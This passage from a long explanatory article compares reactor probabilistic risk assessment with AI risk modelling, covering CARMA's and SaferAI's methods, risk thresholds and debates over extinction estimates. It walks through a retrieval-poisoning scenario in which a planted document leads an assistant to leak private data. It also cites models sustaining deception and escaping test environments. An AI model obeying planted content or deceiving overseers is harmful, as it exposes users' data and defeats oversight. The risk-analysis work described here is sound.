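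Critics object that nobody has tested those estimates. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued in 2021 that the NRC should decide whether new designs need full-scale prototypes before it licenses them for commercial use. His objection is strongest where a low calculated risk would justify removing another layer of protection, such as emergency planning, because that layer could no longer compensate for an error in the PRA. The NRC's October 2026 rule on test data from government demonstration reactors should help test the estimates for common faults, but the data will be of little use for accidents expected once in a million years.

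Critics also question whether the agency can still resist political pressure. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a specific safety reason. Because risk assessment relies on judgement at so many points, reviewers need to be able to reject optimistic estimates without fearing for their jobs.

The change to the ACRS is the hardest of the reforms to justify by the NRC's own standards. The committee proposed the first safety goals and pressed for separate limits on core damage and containment failure. The agency expects the new rule to save about $390,000 a year. Its radiation proposal implies a value of about $10 million for each avoided cancer death. At that value, the reviews the agency is ending would justify their cost if they prevented one death every 27 years.

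## 2023 to 2026: adapting the method to catastrophic risks from AI

Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks for advanced AI in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Under these frameworks, a developer tests a new model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and promises stronger safeguards if those abilities reach a set threshold. Murray, Barrett and colleagues object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) that these thresholds apply to capabilities, which are only the source of a risk. The fission products in a reactor core are also a source of risk, but an inspector who knew exactly how much cesium a core contained would still not know how often it would escape or how many people it would reach.

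The NRC also uses proxies for the risk to the public, such as its target for large early releases, but it can calculate how they relate to that risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that public attempts to estimate AI risk mostly stop at measuring what a model can do. A regulator therefore cannot calculate how much harm a capability threshold permits.

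Some developers also write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun working with them by late 2025. A safety case starts from the claim that the system is safe, while a risk assessment starts from the ways it could cause harm. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers who want a convincing case may define the system's use too narrowly and so leave out some risks.

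Wisakanto and most of her colleagues work at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), which has adapted PRA into a procedure for assessing any kind of harm from an AI system. SaferAI, where Murray and Touzet work, has developed a more numerical method and tried it on cyberattacks.

### What carries over from reactors

Both groups keep Kaplan and Garrick's three questions. They also keep the practice of breaking an accident into steps, estimating each step given the ones before it, and asking experts where data are missing. The parts of a reactor assessment carry over unevenly:

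| Part of a reactor PRA | Nearest AI equivalent | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | Somebody gets around a model's safeguards, or the model makes a serious mistake | Well, though an attacker can choose the moment |
| Safety function | The developer's safeguards and the victim's own defences | Fairly well |
| Failure data | Records of attacks, test scores and expert judgement | Poorly |
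| Source term | None | – |
| Exposed population | The people or organisations that could be harmed | Well for a defined type of attack, poorly for wider effects |

CARMA's project page, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, gives several examples of initiating events. A hostile user might "jailbreak" a model, getting it to ignore its safety restrictions. Somebody might retrain the model in a way that changes its behaviour, the model might get an important fact wrong, or a new version might be far more capable than expected.

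The lack of a source term matters most for estimating the size of a disaster. A reactor cannot release more cesium than its core contains, and analysts can calculate how the wind would carry the material and what dose people would receive. When research showed that less material would escape than the 1982 study assumed, the estimated deaths fell too. No comparable measurable substance connects an AI system to its victims, so analysts have to estimate the final damage directly and cannot use better physics to correct their estimate.

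The other large gap is the lack of failure data. The 1975 team could use the failure rates of pumps and valves to calculate how often a cooling system would fail. According to Wisakanto and colleagues, nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates. Unlike a pump, a model may also get around a restriction in a way its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the problem to assessing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

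### Looking for hazards

CARMA's assessors therefore examine the features of the whole system, which they call aspects. These fall into four categories:

- Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning.
- Domain knowledge is what it knows about sensitive subjects, such as biology or computer security.
- Affordances are the tools, access and surroundings that let it act, such as an internet connection.
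- Impact domains are the places where harm would occur, such as people's health, public institutions or ecosystems.

Assessors imagine each aspect at the highest level plausible for this system, keep everything else the same, and look for harms that become possible. For example, a model that knows a lot about computer security may be fairly harmless while it can only answer questions, but could do much more damage with direct access to a company's network. Assessors call this bottleneck analysis because it shows which missing factor limits the harm.

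Wisakanto and colleagues also look separately for harm from incompetence and harm from competence. Reactor analysts deal almost entirely with the first kind, such as a pump that does not start or an operator who misreads an instrument. An AI system can also cause harm by doing a task well, for instance when a criminal assigns the task. An analyst who searched only for malfunctions would miss these cases, which the researchers expect to include the most harmful ones.

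In more thorough assessments, the team also considers pairs of aspects. Twenty aspects form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so Wisakanto and colleagues suggest covering the larger groups by drawing on known and imagined threats instead of checking every group.

They accept that nobody can list every way an AI system might cause harm, and they aim for a broad sample. Rasmussen's team could work from a reactor's limited number of safety systems, but general-purpose AI has no short list of barriers that every disaster must get past.

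### One entry, from hazard to report card

Each scenario becomes an entry in a spreadsheet. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate the six parts of a scenario with an AI assistant that answers questions from a collection of documents:

1. The source is the assistant's ability to take in documents from outside.
2. The hazard is that somebody could plant a misleading document.
3. In the intermediate step, the assistant adds the document to its collection.
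4. The problem spreads when the assistant retrieves the document during routine work and acts on it.
5. The assistant then sends private data to an outsider.
6. The harm is a loss of privacy and security for the people concerned.

Assessors can build such a chain forwards, as in an event tree, or backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree.

The example has no probabilities, so the following ones are invented. Suppose the assessors think there is a 0.5 chance that somebody plants such a document within a year, a 0.6 chance that the assistant then acts on it, and a 0.5 chance that private data gets out as a result. The probability of the whole scenario is

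0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15,

or odds of about 1 to 6. The assessors record a band instead of this exact number. The framework has nine likelihood bands, and this scenario falls in the highest, which runs from even odds to 1 to 10. The lowest band is for odds longer than one to a trillion. If a new filter stopped nine out of ten leaks, the probability would fall to 0.015 and the scenario would move to a lower band.

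The assessors then choose one of six severity levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe. Reference examples describe each level by measures such as deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. A leak of a few customer records would probably rank near the bottom, while a leak of passwords that control a power grid could rank much higher. The assessors can record both outcomes, each with its own likelihood, like separate lines in Kaplan and Garrick's table.

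Each entry must also state the main assumptions, the quality of the evidence, possible biases and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. In this example, a reviewer might ask why the assessors thought the assistant would obey the planted document 60 percent of the time, and whether anyone had tested this. If several assessors work on a system, they make their estimates independently and then compare their reasons. Where they still disagree, the team keeps the highest estimate that has a good justification.

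The spreadsheet converts each pair of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. A final report card shows the highest level for each group of aspects and for the whole system. It also sorts the results by six kinds of damage to society, including failures of critical infrastructure and public health.

Using the highest level keeps a serious scenario from being averaged out, but it ignores how many scenarios there are. If ten independent scenarios each have a 5 percent chance of causing the same serious harm, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent, yet the report card shows the level for 5 percent. Farmer's 1967 limit line had the same weakness. CARMA's report comes with a table that counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, so a careful reader can notice the problem, but the headline number does not account for it.

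The bands also represent less uncertainty than they seem to. A band covering a factor of ten extends only about a factor of three either way from its middle. Lewis and colleagues thought a factor of five was too narrow for reactors, which had far better data. An assessor who is unsure may need to record several adjacent bands.

CARMA released a trial version of the spreadsheet in November 2024 and the paper in April 2025, when initial user testing was still under way.

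### A formula for the damage from cyberattacks

SaferAI's method gives a result in dollars per year. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected damage from one type of attack as

attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack.

The first two terms together give the frequency of initiating events. To estimate the probability of success, the analysts divide the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics. They estimate the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded, then multiply these probabilities. The arithmetic is the same as in a reactor's event tree, because each successful step by the attacker means that a defence has failed.

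Small changes can add up quickly in such a formula. Suppose 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, an attack has six steps that each succeed 70 percent of the time, and a successful attack costs the victim $100,000. The expected damage is

100 × 10 × 0.7⁶ × $100,000 = $11.8 million a year.

If AI raises the success rate of each step to 80 percent, the damage rises to $26.2 million. If it also brings in 30 percent more attackers and lets each make 30 percent more attempts, the total is $44.3 million, nearly four times the original figure, although no input rose by more than 30 percent.

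SaferAI's analysts decided against mapping every route through a computer network. Such a map would be closer to a fault tree, but no single network could represent a whole class of victims, little data exists at that level of detail, and experts would have had to estimate too many numbers. Another team, Rodriguez and colleagues, measured how much AI lowers the cost of the most expensive steps instead of how much it raises their chance of success. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because they are easier to combine and to apply to other kinds of risk.

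The calculation leaves out some connections between its parts, such as the likelihood that more people will attempt attacks if attacks succeed more often. Each step either succeeds or fails, as in the 1975 study, so the model cannot represent partial success. The analysts also considered a "leak" term for causes that nobody has modelled, but set it to zero for simplicity. Kaplan and Garrick had proposed an extra line in the risk table for these causes.

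### Choosing nine scenarios

The analysts defined each scenario by its attacker, its target and its method. Attackers ranged from amateurs to the most capable national agencies. The examples in the methodology paper alone would produce 560 combinations, so the analysts kept those that were realistic and, where possible, had happened often before. The cyber study ended up with nine:

| Attackers | Scenarios |
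|---|---|
| Amateurs | Phishing (tricking people with deceptive messages) |
| Somewhat more capable criminals | Data theft; stealing and selling login details |
| Organised criminal groups | Knocking services offline; ransomware against small companies; ransomware against large companies |
| Highly capable groups | Disrupting small infrastructure sites; disrupting large ones |
| The most capable states | Espionage |

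The analysts also required that AI be likely to make a noticeable difference in each scenario. This was a sensible way to use limited time, but it means that if most of the nine scenarios show an increase in risk, that is partly because of how they were chosen. Adding up the nine would also not give the world's total risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks, because they cover only part of it.

For each scenario, the analysts estimated the damage attackers would cause without significant help from AI, mostly from records covering the previous two or three years. Attackers seldom report their failures and victims often keep quiet, so these records are much less complete than a power plant's maintenance log. A security expert reviewed each estimate. As a test, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. That is encouraging,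 but it shows only that he could spot deliberate errors, and he might still miss a mistake that most experts share.

### Using test scores as evidence

The analysts then needed to know how much AI would change each number. They had no direct measurements, so they used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI models. Cybench contains 40 exercises from computer security competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find.

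Analysts ranked the problems by difficulty and selected about five from each benchmark. For a given problem, they asked experts to imagine a model that could reliably solve it but nothing harder, and to estimate, for example, how many attackers there would be if attackers had that model. Repeating the question for harder problems produces a table that links test scores to risk. When a developer releases a new model, an analyst can look up its score instead of asking the experts again. The table stops being useful once models can solve nearly all the problems, because the scores no longer distinguish one model from another.

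The method works only if success in these tests helps predict success in real attacks. Neither benchmark measures how well a model can deceive people, but the analysts had to use them for phishing too. A reactor analyst would have a similar problem if the only data on diesel generators came from pump tests.

The study also assumed that attackers had full use of the AI model's dangerous abilities, either because they had got around its safeguards or because they had altered a freely available model. The calculation thus leaves out the developer's safeguards, much as Sandia's analysts assumed in 1982 that every safety feature had failed. It also leaves out any improvement in how defenders use AI. The results therefore show what attackers might gain if nobody responded.

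### Human experts and simulated ones

The analysts approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. It had ten uncertain quantities and five levels of AI ability, so each expert made 50 estimates. For each one, the expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. After a group discussion, the experts estimated everything again.

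Experts whose views are far from the group's should usually give wider ranges, since the others may know something they do not. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their ranges averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. One expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Another gave an estimate one-third of the starting value without AI, apparently because they overlooked that value.

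For the other eight scenarios, the analysts used five simulated experts, which were copies of the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 told to answer as security specialists with different backgrounds. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70 percent. When the analysts combined all the estimates, the increase in total risk calculated from the human estimates was in some cases more than ten times as large as the increase calculated from the simulated ones.

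Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. But eight of the nine results come from a method whose estimates differed from those of human experts by a factor of ten in the only direct comparison, so those eight are best treated as provisional.

### Combining the estimates

Murray and colleagues put the estimates into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each uncertain quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the quantities leading into it. In their network, the test scores influence the number of attackers, their attempts, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage. The analysts then combine the quantities by Monte Carlo simulation, as the 1975 team did. Each round uses one randomly chosen expert's estimates, so a pessimist's answers stay together. Mixing answers from different experts within a round would cancel out some of their disagreement.

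For quantities without a natural upper limit, the analysts use a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the number of active groups is most likely 2 but could be anything from 1 to 15. The mean is (1 + 8 + 15)/6 = 4, twice the most likely value. Now suppose a simulated expert thinks AI will raise the most likely number to 2.5, but gives a range of only 1 to 4. The mean falls to (1 + 10 + 4)/6 = 2.5, even though the expert predicted more groups, because the new range leaves out the high values.

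The study had this problem in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, where the AI of late 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts' rationale was that current tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers, which is possible. But their ranges were also much narrower than those in the original estimates, and Murray and colleagues think both factors contributed to the apparent reduction. These two results are therefore weak evidence that AI makes such attacks less harmful.

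### What the study found

The analysts compared the risk without AI to the risk with AI at two levels of ability. The lower level matched the best systems they knew of in October 2025, which solved 55 percent of Cybench and 12.5 percent of BountyBench. Later models exceed this level. The higher level was a hypothetical model that could solve every problem in both tests.

At the lower level, estimated risk was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It increased most for phishing by amateurs, but the two benchmarks fit that scenario worst. At the higher level, the estimates rose significantly again. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

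No single part of the formula explained most of the increase across the scenarios. To compare the parts, the analysts used logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. For example, if AI doubles the number of attackers, raises their success rate by half and adds 20 percent to the damage, the total rises by a factor of 3.6. On a logarithmic scale, the additional attackers account for 54 percent of that increase, the better success rate for 32 percent and the greater damage for 14 percent. In the study, the breakdown varied widely between scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker never had the largest share. The simulated experts' answers cited limited infrastructure and the fear of arrest as constraints on that number.

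The chance that an attack would succeed rose in seven scenarios, but not in those for espionage and data theft. The analysts also examined whether AI would let attackers take on bigger targets. They found little sign of this for ransomware, because the number of groups attacking small companies grew while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. The evidence for infrastructure was mixed. More attackers turned to large sites, but successful attacks increased less there than at small ones.

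The ranges in the main results cover only the middle half of the estimates, so they look much narrower than the 90 percent ranges in reactor studies. In the human experts' results for ransomware, the mean was above this middle half, so more than three-quarters of the sampled values were below the mean, and a small number of very high ones pulled it up. A lognormal estimate has a mean this high only if its error factor is more than about 9, which implies a wider range than NUREG-1150 gives for core damage at most of its plants. The uncertainty also generally grew with AI ability.

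These ranges describe uncertainty about the average yearly damage, not how much worse than average a bad year could be, so the study has nothing like an exceedance curve. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare, extremely costly attacks may account for much of the expected damage and that analysts should model them separately. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and published them mainly so that other experts can say where they disagree.

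Other researchers have made numerical risk estimates that assume a hypothetical finding. Righetti, for example, estimated how much more likely a deliberately caused epidemic would become if tests showed that AI gave more science students the skills to cause one. Such estimates help people decide which test results should cause alarm, but the overall risk also depends on how likely those results are.

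### Who models, who checks and who decides

Touzet and colleagues compared the use of risk models in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five industries combine probability estimates with fixed requirements, such as the NRC's rules on safety margins, that apply however unlikely an event may be.

Touzet and colleagues want the same combination for AI, where fixed requirements are harder to verify. An engineer can calculate from a containment's design what pressure it should withstand. Developers train an AI model by automatically adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than designing its behaviour part by part, and they can explain only some of what it does. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety developers could prove, at least for the most severe dangers.

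It also describes one way to divide the work, in which regulators would require developers to model the risks of their systems, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with preset limits before allowing a system to be used. Touzet and colleagues leave those limits to policymakers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls on the companies that sign it to model the largest risks.

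American reactor owners work under a similar arrangement, but their auditors have a published standard and decades of assessments for comparison. Auditors of AI risk assessments have neither yet, and few people understand both AI and a field such as computer security. Murray and colleagues say a single scenario can take each expert up to a month of part-time work. If nine experts each assessed all nine cyber scenarios, the work would take up to 81 months of part-time labor, not counting biological weapons or loss of control. Simulated experts would make this workload practical, but an auditor would then be relying on one AI model to assess how dangerous another is.

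## The dispute over numerical risk estimates for AI

Touzet and colleagues leave the limits on AI risk to policymakers. An earlier paper by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), examines how such limits might work. It defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. To give an example with invented numbers, a regulator might say that releasing a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points.

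### The case for setting limits in advance

A company that has spent heavily on a model has an incentive to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a risk limit beforehand makes this harder. The limit also gives different dangers a common unit, so that a company can spend its safety budget consistently, and lets engineers find the cheapest safeguard that works.

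Suppose a new model would raise the chance in the example by 0.4 percentage points. A filter on dangerous requests would reduce that increase to 0.2 points, and identity checks would reduce it to 0.1, so only the identity checks would meet the limit of 0.1. If the true increase without safeguards were 1.2 points, three times the estimate, identity checks would still be the better safeguard, but they would leave an increase of 0.3 points, three times the limit. An uncertain estimate is therefore more useful for choosing between safeguards than for approving a release. The NRC took a similar view of the Reactor Safety Study in 1979.

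Risk limits in other industries vary too widely to give much guidance on what limit to set for AI. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people, in which the acceptable frequency ranges from once in a million years to once in 100 billion years. Regulators must also choose a baseline for measuring the risk a new model adds. If the baseline already includes competitors' models, every company can claim that its own model adds little risk.

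A strict limit also rewards companies for producing low estimates, and estimates of AI risk are already unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which companies can test more easily than risk. That is a reasonable compromise, but any error in the risk estimate carries over into the capability threshold.

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer, giving only personal views, makes a blunter case for numbers. In a well-run refinery, the largest single risk that managers routinely accept is roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. The median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts put the chance of human extinction at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist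 Arthur Compton decided he would leave if the chance of a bomb igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. The survey's lower figure, 5 percent, is about 17,000 times Compton's limit.

The engineer admits that the comparison is rough. The survey covers a whole field rather than one project in one year, and the calculation leaves out the benefits of AI. The essay's more practical demand is that developers state their residual risk, the risk that remains after all their safeguards. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a massive research effort on making AI safe would cut it by another factor of 10. Starting from 5 percent, that leaves a risk between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,000, still 17 to 170 times Compton's limit. Stating these guesses lets critics dispute each one.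 The engineer knew of no major developer that had published anything similar.

Some people also use such numbers to decide what work is worth doing. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. The multiplication is correct, but with a reduction of only one in a billion, it would give about eight lives.

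### Russell's comparison with nuclear power

In Damian Whitworth's late 2025 newspaper interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, compares the acceptable risks of nuclear power and AI. He argues that if one nuclear meltdown in ten million years is acceptable, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion per year. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

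Whitworth lists estimates of catastrophe by the heads of AI companies, from 10 percent (Sundar Pichai of Google) to 25 percent (Dario Amodei of Anthropic). Dividing these by Russell's limits gives

0.10 / 0.00000001 = 10 million

0.25 / 0.000000001 = 250 million.

Both are far above his stated result. To get 100,000 to a million, he would need a risk of about 0.1 percent per year. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over a century gives that annual rate, but he does not say he meant this.

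The period matters because Russell's limits are yearly and the executives' estimates, as quoted, don't specify a period. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated a greater than 10 percent chance of extinction within the next decade, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). That is at least 1 percent per year, or 1 million to 10 million times Russell's limits.

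Some of the estimates are also conditional. In an interview with Handelsblatt (2026), Russell describes them as the chance of extinction if companies succeed in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least equals people in every respect. He puts the chance that the necessary breakthroughs arrive before the investment bubble bursts at about 25 percent. If the chance of extinction given AGI is 10 percent, the risk from breakthroughs in that period is 2.5 percent, and any AGI built later would add to it. Treating the 10 percent as the overall risk would be similar to the mistake made by readers of the Salem figure who overlooked that the 100,000 deaths were conditional on an SST1 release.

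Russell's starting figure, one in ten million, is a thousand times stricter than regulators' usual target for a meltdown. The NRC's target for core damage is one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, and the IAEA uses the same figure for existing plants. Russell's figure matches Britain's objective for accidents that kill 100 or more people, but the upper level for those accidents is one in 100,000. Russell has also varied the figure. In February 2026 he attributed the limit of one in ten million to European nuclear plants and gave a factor of 10 to 50 million, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). A version reported by the columnist Tanit Koch starts from one meltdown in a million years.

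The table keeps Russell's assumption that the limit for extinction should be 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown:

| Acceptable meltdown frequency, per year | Resulting limit for extinction, per year | How far a risk of 0.1 percent per year exceeds it | How far a risk of 1 percent per year exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (Russell) | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1 million to 10 million times |
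| 1 in a million (Koch's version) | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 100,000 to 1 million times |
| 1 in 10,000 (NRC core damage target) | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 100 to 1,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The assumption is too lenient, because most core melts would kill few people or none, while extinction would kill about eight billion. Later British versions of Farmer's line kept frequency times harm constant. By that rule, a limit of one accident with 100 deaths in 100,000 years would allow eight billion deaths only once in 8 trillion years. Nobody could show that any technology meets that limit.

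Russell's multiple is therefore wrong, but his basic point holds. At 1 percent per year, the risk of extinction would be 100 times the NRC's target for core damage, an accident that nearly everyone near the plant would normally survive. A regulator who believed the executives' estimates could not approve their products under any nuclear standard. However, the comparison is only as reliable as those estimates, which Russell takes from other people.

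### The case against extinction estimates

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction by AI.

A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting similar past cases, as car insurers do. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as precedents for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps estimate how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

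A forecaster can also calculate a risk from a theory. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand how impact energy relates to frequency, so they can estimate how often a much larger asteroid will hit. No comparable theory covers technological progress and government policy, which are the main unknowns for AI.

The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a forecasting tournament from late 2022 in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median estimate of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on other questions. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 percent or less.

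A forecaster's good record on other questions does not show that they are right about rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives an answer below 1 percent. The second forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the two answered different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first scored better under a common scoring rule.

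The figure of a trillion questions is so high partly because one forecaster may happen to get easier questions than the other. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. That is still far more than anyone answers, and about 1,000 of them would have to concern events with a probability below 1 percent, so the conclusion holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and forecasting attracts people who already worry about extinction. These biases are plausible, but nobody has measured them. The main argument, that nobody can justify an estimate such as 10 percent, applies equally to an estimate of one in a million, so a government can't use it to show that the risk is negligible.

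Engineers have a related complaint that the accident itself is undefined. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, treats risk as the product of a hazard, the people exposed to it and their vulnerability. Everyone is exposed, but he objects that "AI" is too vague to be a hazard. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the forecasters give a probability and a consequence without a scenario. An engineer could not reduce such a risk, because the estimate doesn't identify what has to fail. MIRI's reliability engineer, who thinks extinction very likely, concedes that traditional risk assessment mostly fails for the long-term effects of smarter-than-human AI.

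### Stating ignorance without a single probability

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (May 2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposed using the mathematics of Dempster-Shafer theory to report how much an expert does not know. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.

He starts with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. What can you say about the probability of rolling a star?

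- The belief is 1/6, because you know of one side with a star.
- The plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides are certainly blank.
- The probability, estimated from the sides you have seen, is 1/3.

The gap between belief and plausibility measures how much you don't know. If you looked at the other three sides, all three numbers would become equal.

For AI, an expert divides 100 percent between evidence for a catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is then C, plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates probability as C / (C + N). He applies this to a study in which a group of skeptics put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a concerned group put it at 25 percent. The following numbers would produce those answers:

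| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

Although the two groups' probabilities differ by a factor of 250, it is mathematically possible that they have the same belief and disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much they know. Lohn notes, however, that the groups' stated reasons suggest that their beliefs differ as well.

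The method can also combine experts. Suppose one is 15 percent certain of a catastrophe and another 20 percent. If both are certain that there will otherwise be no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining weight is conflict:

0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29.

Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief is 3 percent and plausibility is 3 + 29 = 32 percent. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2 percent, for both. The results change again if the experts meant something else by the remaining 85 and 80 percent:

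| How the analyst treats the two experts | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe, Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe, Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| As above, but each expert is only 30 percent reliable, Yager's rule | 7.6% | 59% |
| The rest is ignorance, either rule | 32% | 100% |

This is good evidence that analysts should ask experts what they mean, but it is also a weakness of the method, because the analyst's choice of rule can matter as much as the experts' answers. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. Ten independent experts, each 15 percent certain of catastrophe and undecided about the rest, would have a combined belief of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80 percent. That result would be absurd if they had all read the same articles. Lohn recommends a method that works more like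 averaging for such cases. He acknowledges that the rules can produce paradoxes and that the inputs are still guesses about something nobody can measure.

The method also does not specify which number a regulator should compare with a limit. With a limit of 1 percent, the concerned group's belief of 0.05 percent would pass and its plausibility of 99.85 percent would fail. Russell's position implies using plausibility, since he wants developers to prove that their systems are safe. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compares this requirement to a barrier across a racetrack. A developer might reply that a government should restrict a product only on positive evidence of danger, which means using belief. Better estimates of either number will not settle this disagreement, because it is about who bears the burden of proof.

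### Misuse and loss of control

The objections to extinction estimates apply less strongly to risk estimates for narrow kinds of misuse. Lohn points out that cyberattacks are common enough for analysts to collect statistics and trace the steps of an attack. SaferAI's cyber study relied on such records, although they are incomplete.

For harms that already happen without AI, Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring the increase AI causes in absolute terms. A 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is much worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks, because heart attacks kill far more people. Analysts can also check predictions of such increases. If an industry normally suffers 1,000 successful attacks a year and a model predicts that AI will add 50 percent, the extra 500 should stand out, because chance alone would typically move the total by only about 32. A 5 percent increase,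 or 50 attacks, would be much harder to detect. In either case, analysts would have to rule out other causes.

Biological attacks are rarer, but analysts can still divide them into stages. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking a different assessor how AI affects each stage: coming up with the idea for a weapon, acquiring the material, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one stage is less able to adjust the estimate to reach a convenient total.

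Loss of control has no such baseline. Researchers have measured a few possible steps towards it. Lohn cites a study in which AI models kept up deceptive behaviour 85 percent of the time, but he says experts still don't know when a model would start deceiving people or how society would respond. In a hypothetical case, a catastrophe might require a model to begin a dangerous deception, keep it up, and defeat every attempt to stop it. If the probability of the middle step is 85 percent and the other two could each be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, the probability of catastrophe ranges from about one in a million to 21 percent. Measuring the middle step precisely hardly narrows that range.

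A single figure for "AI risk" combines numbers of very different quality. Russell told NDTV in February 2026 that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. They could then use numerical limits for cybercrime before there is agreement on the probability of extinction.

### Near misses as data

Koessler and colleagues want companies and regulators to collect data on near misses and small-scale harm, since there have been few large accidents to learn from. Nuclear analysts already use such data in precursor studies.

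For AI, analysts lack a model of how likely a near miss was to become a catastrophe. Suppose a developer records 20 cases in a year of a model escaping a restricted test environment. If one such case in 1,000 would lead to a catastrophe, the expected frequency is 0.02 per year. If only one in a billion would, it is 0.00000002. Analysts cannot tell from the 20 cases which rate is closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor's asteroid example points to the same gap, since astronomers can learn about large impacts from counts of small ones only because they know how the two are related.

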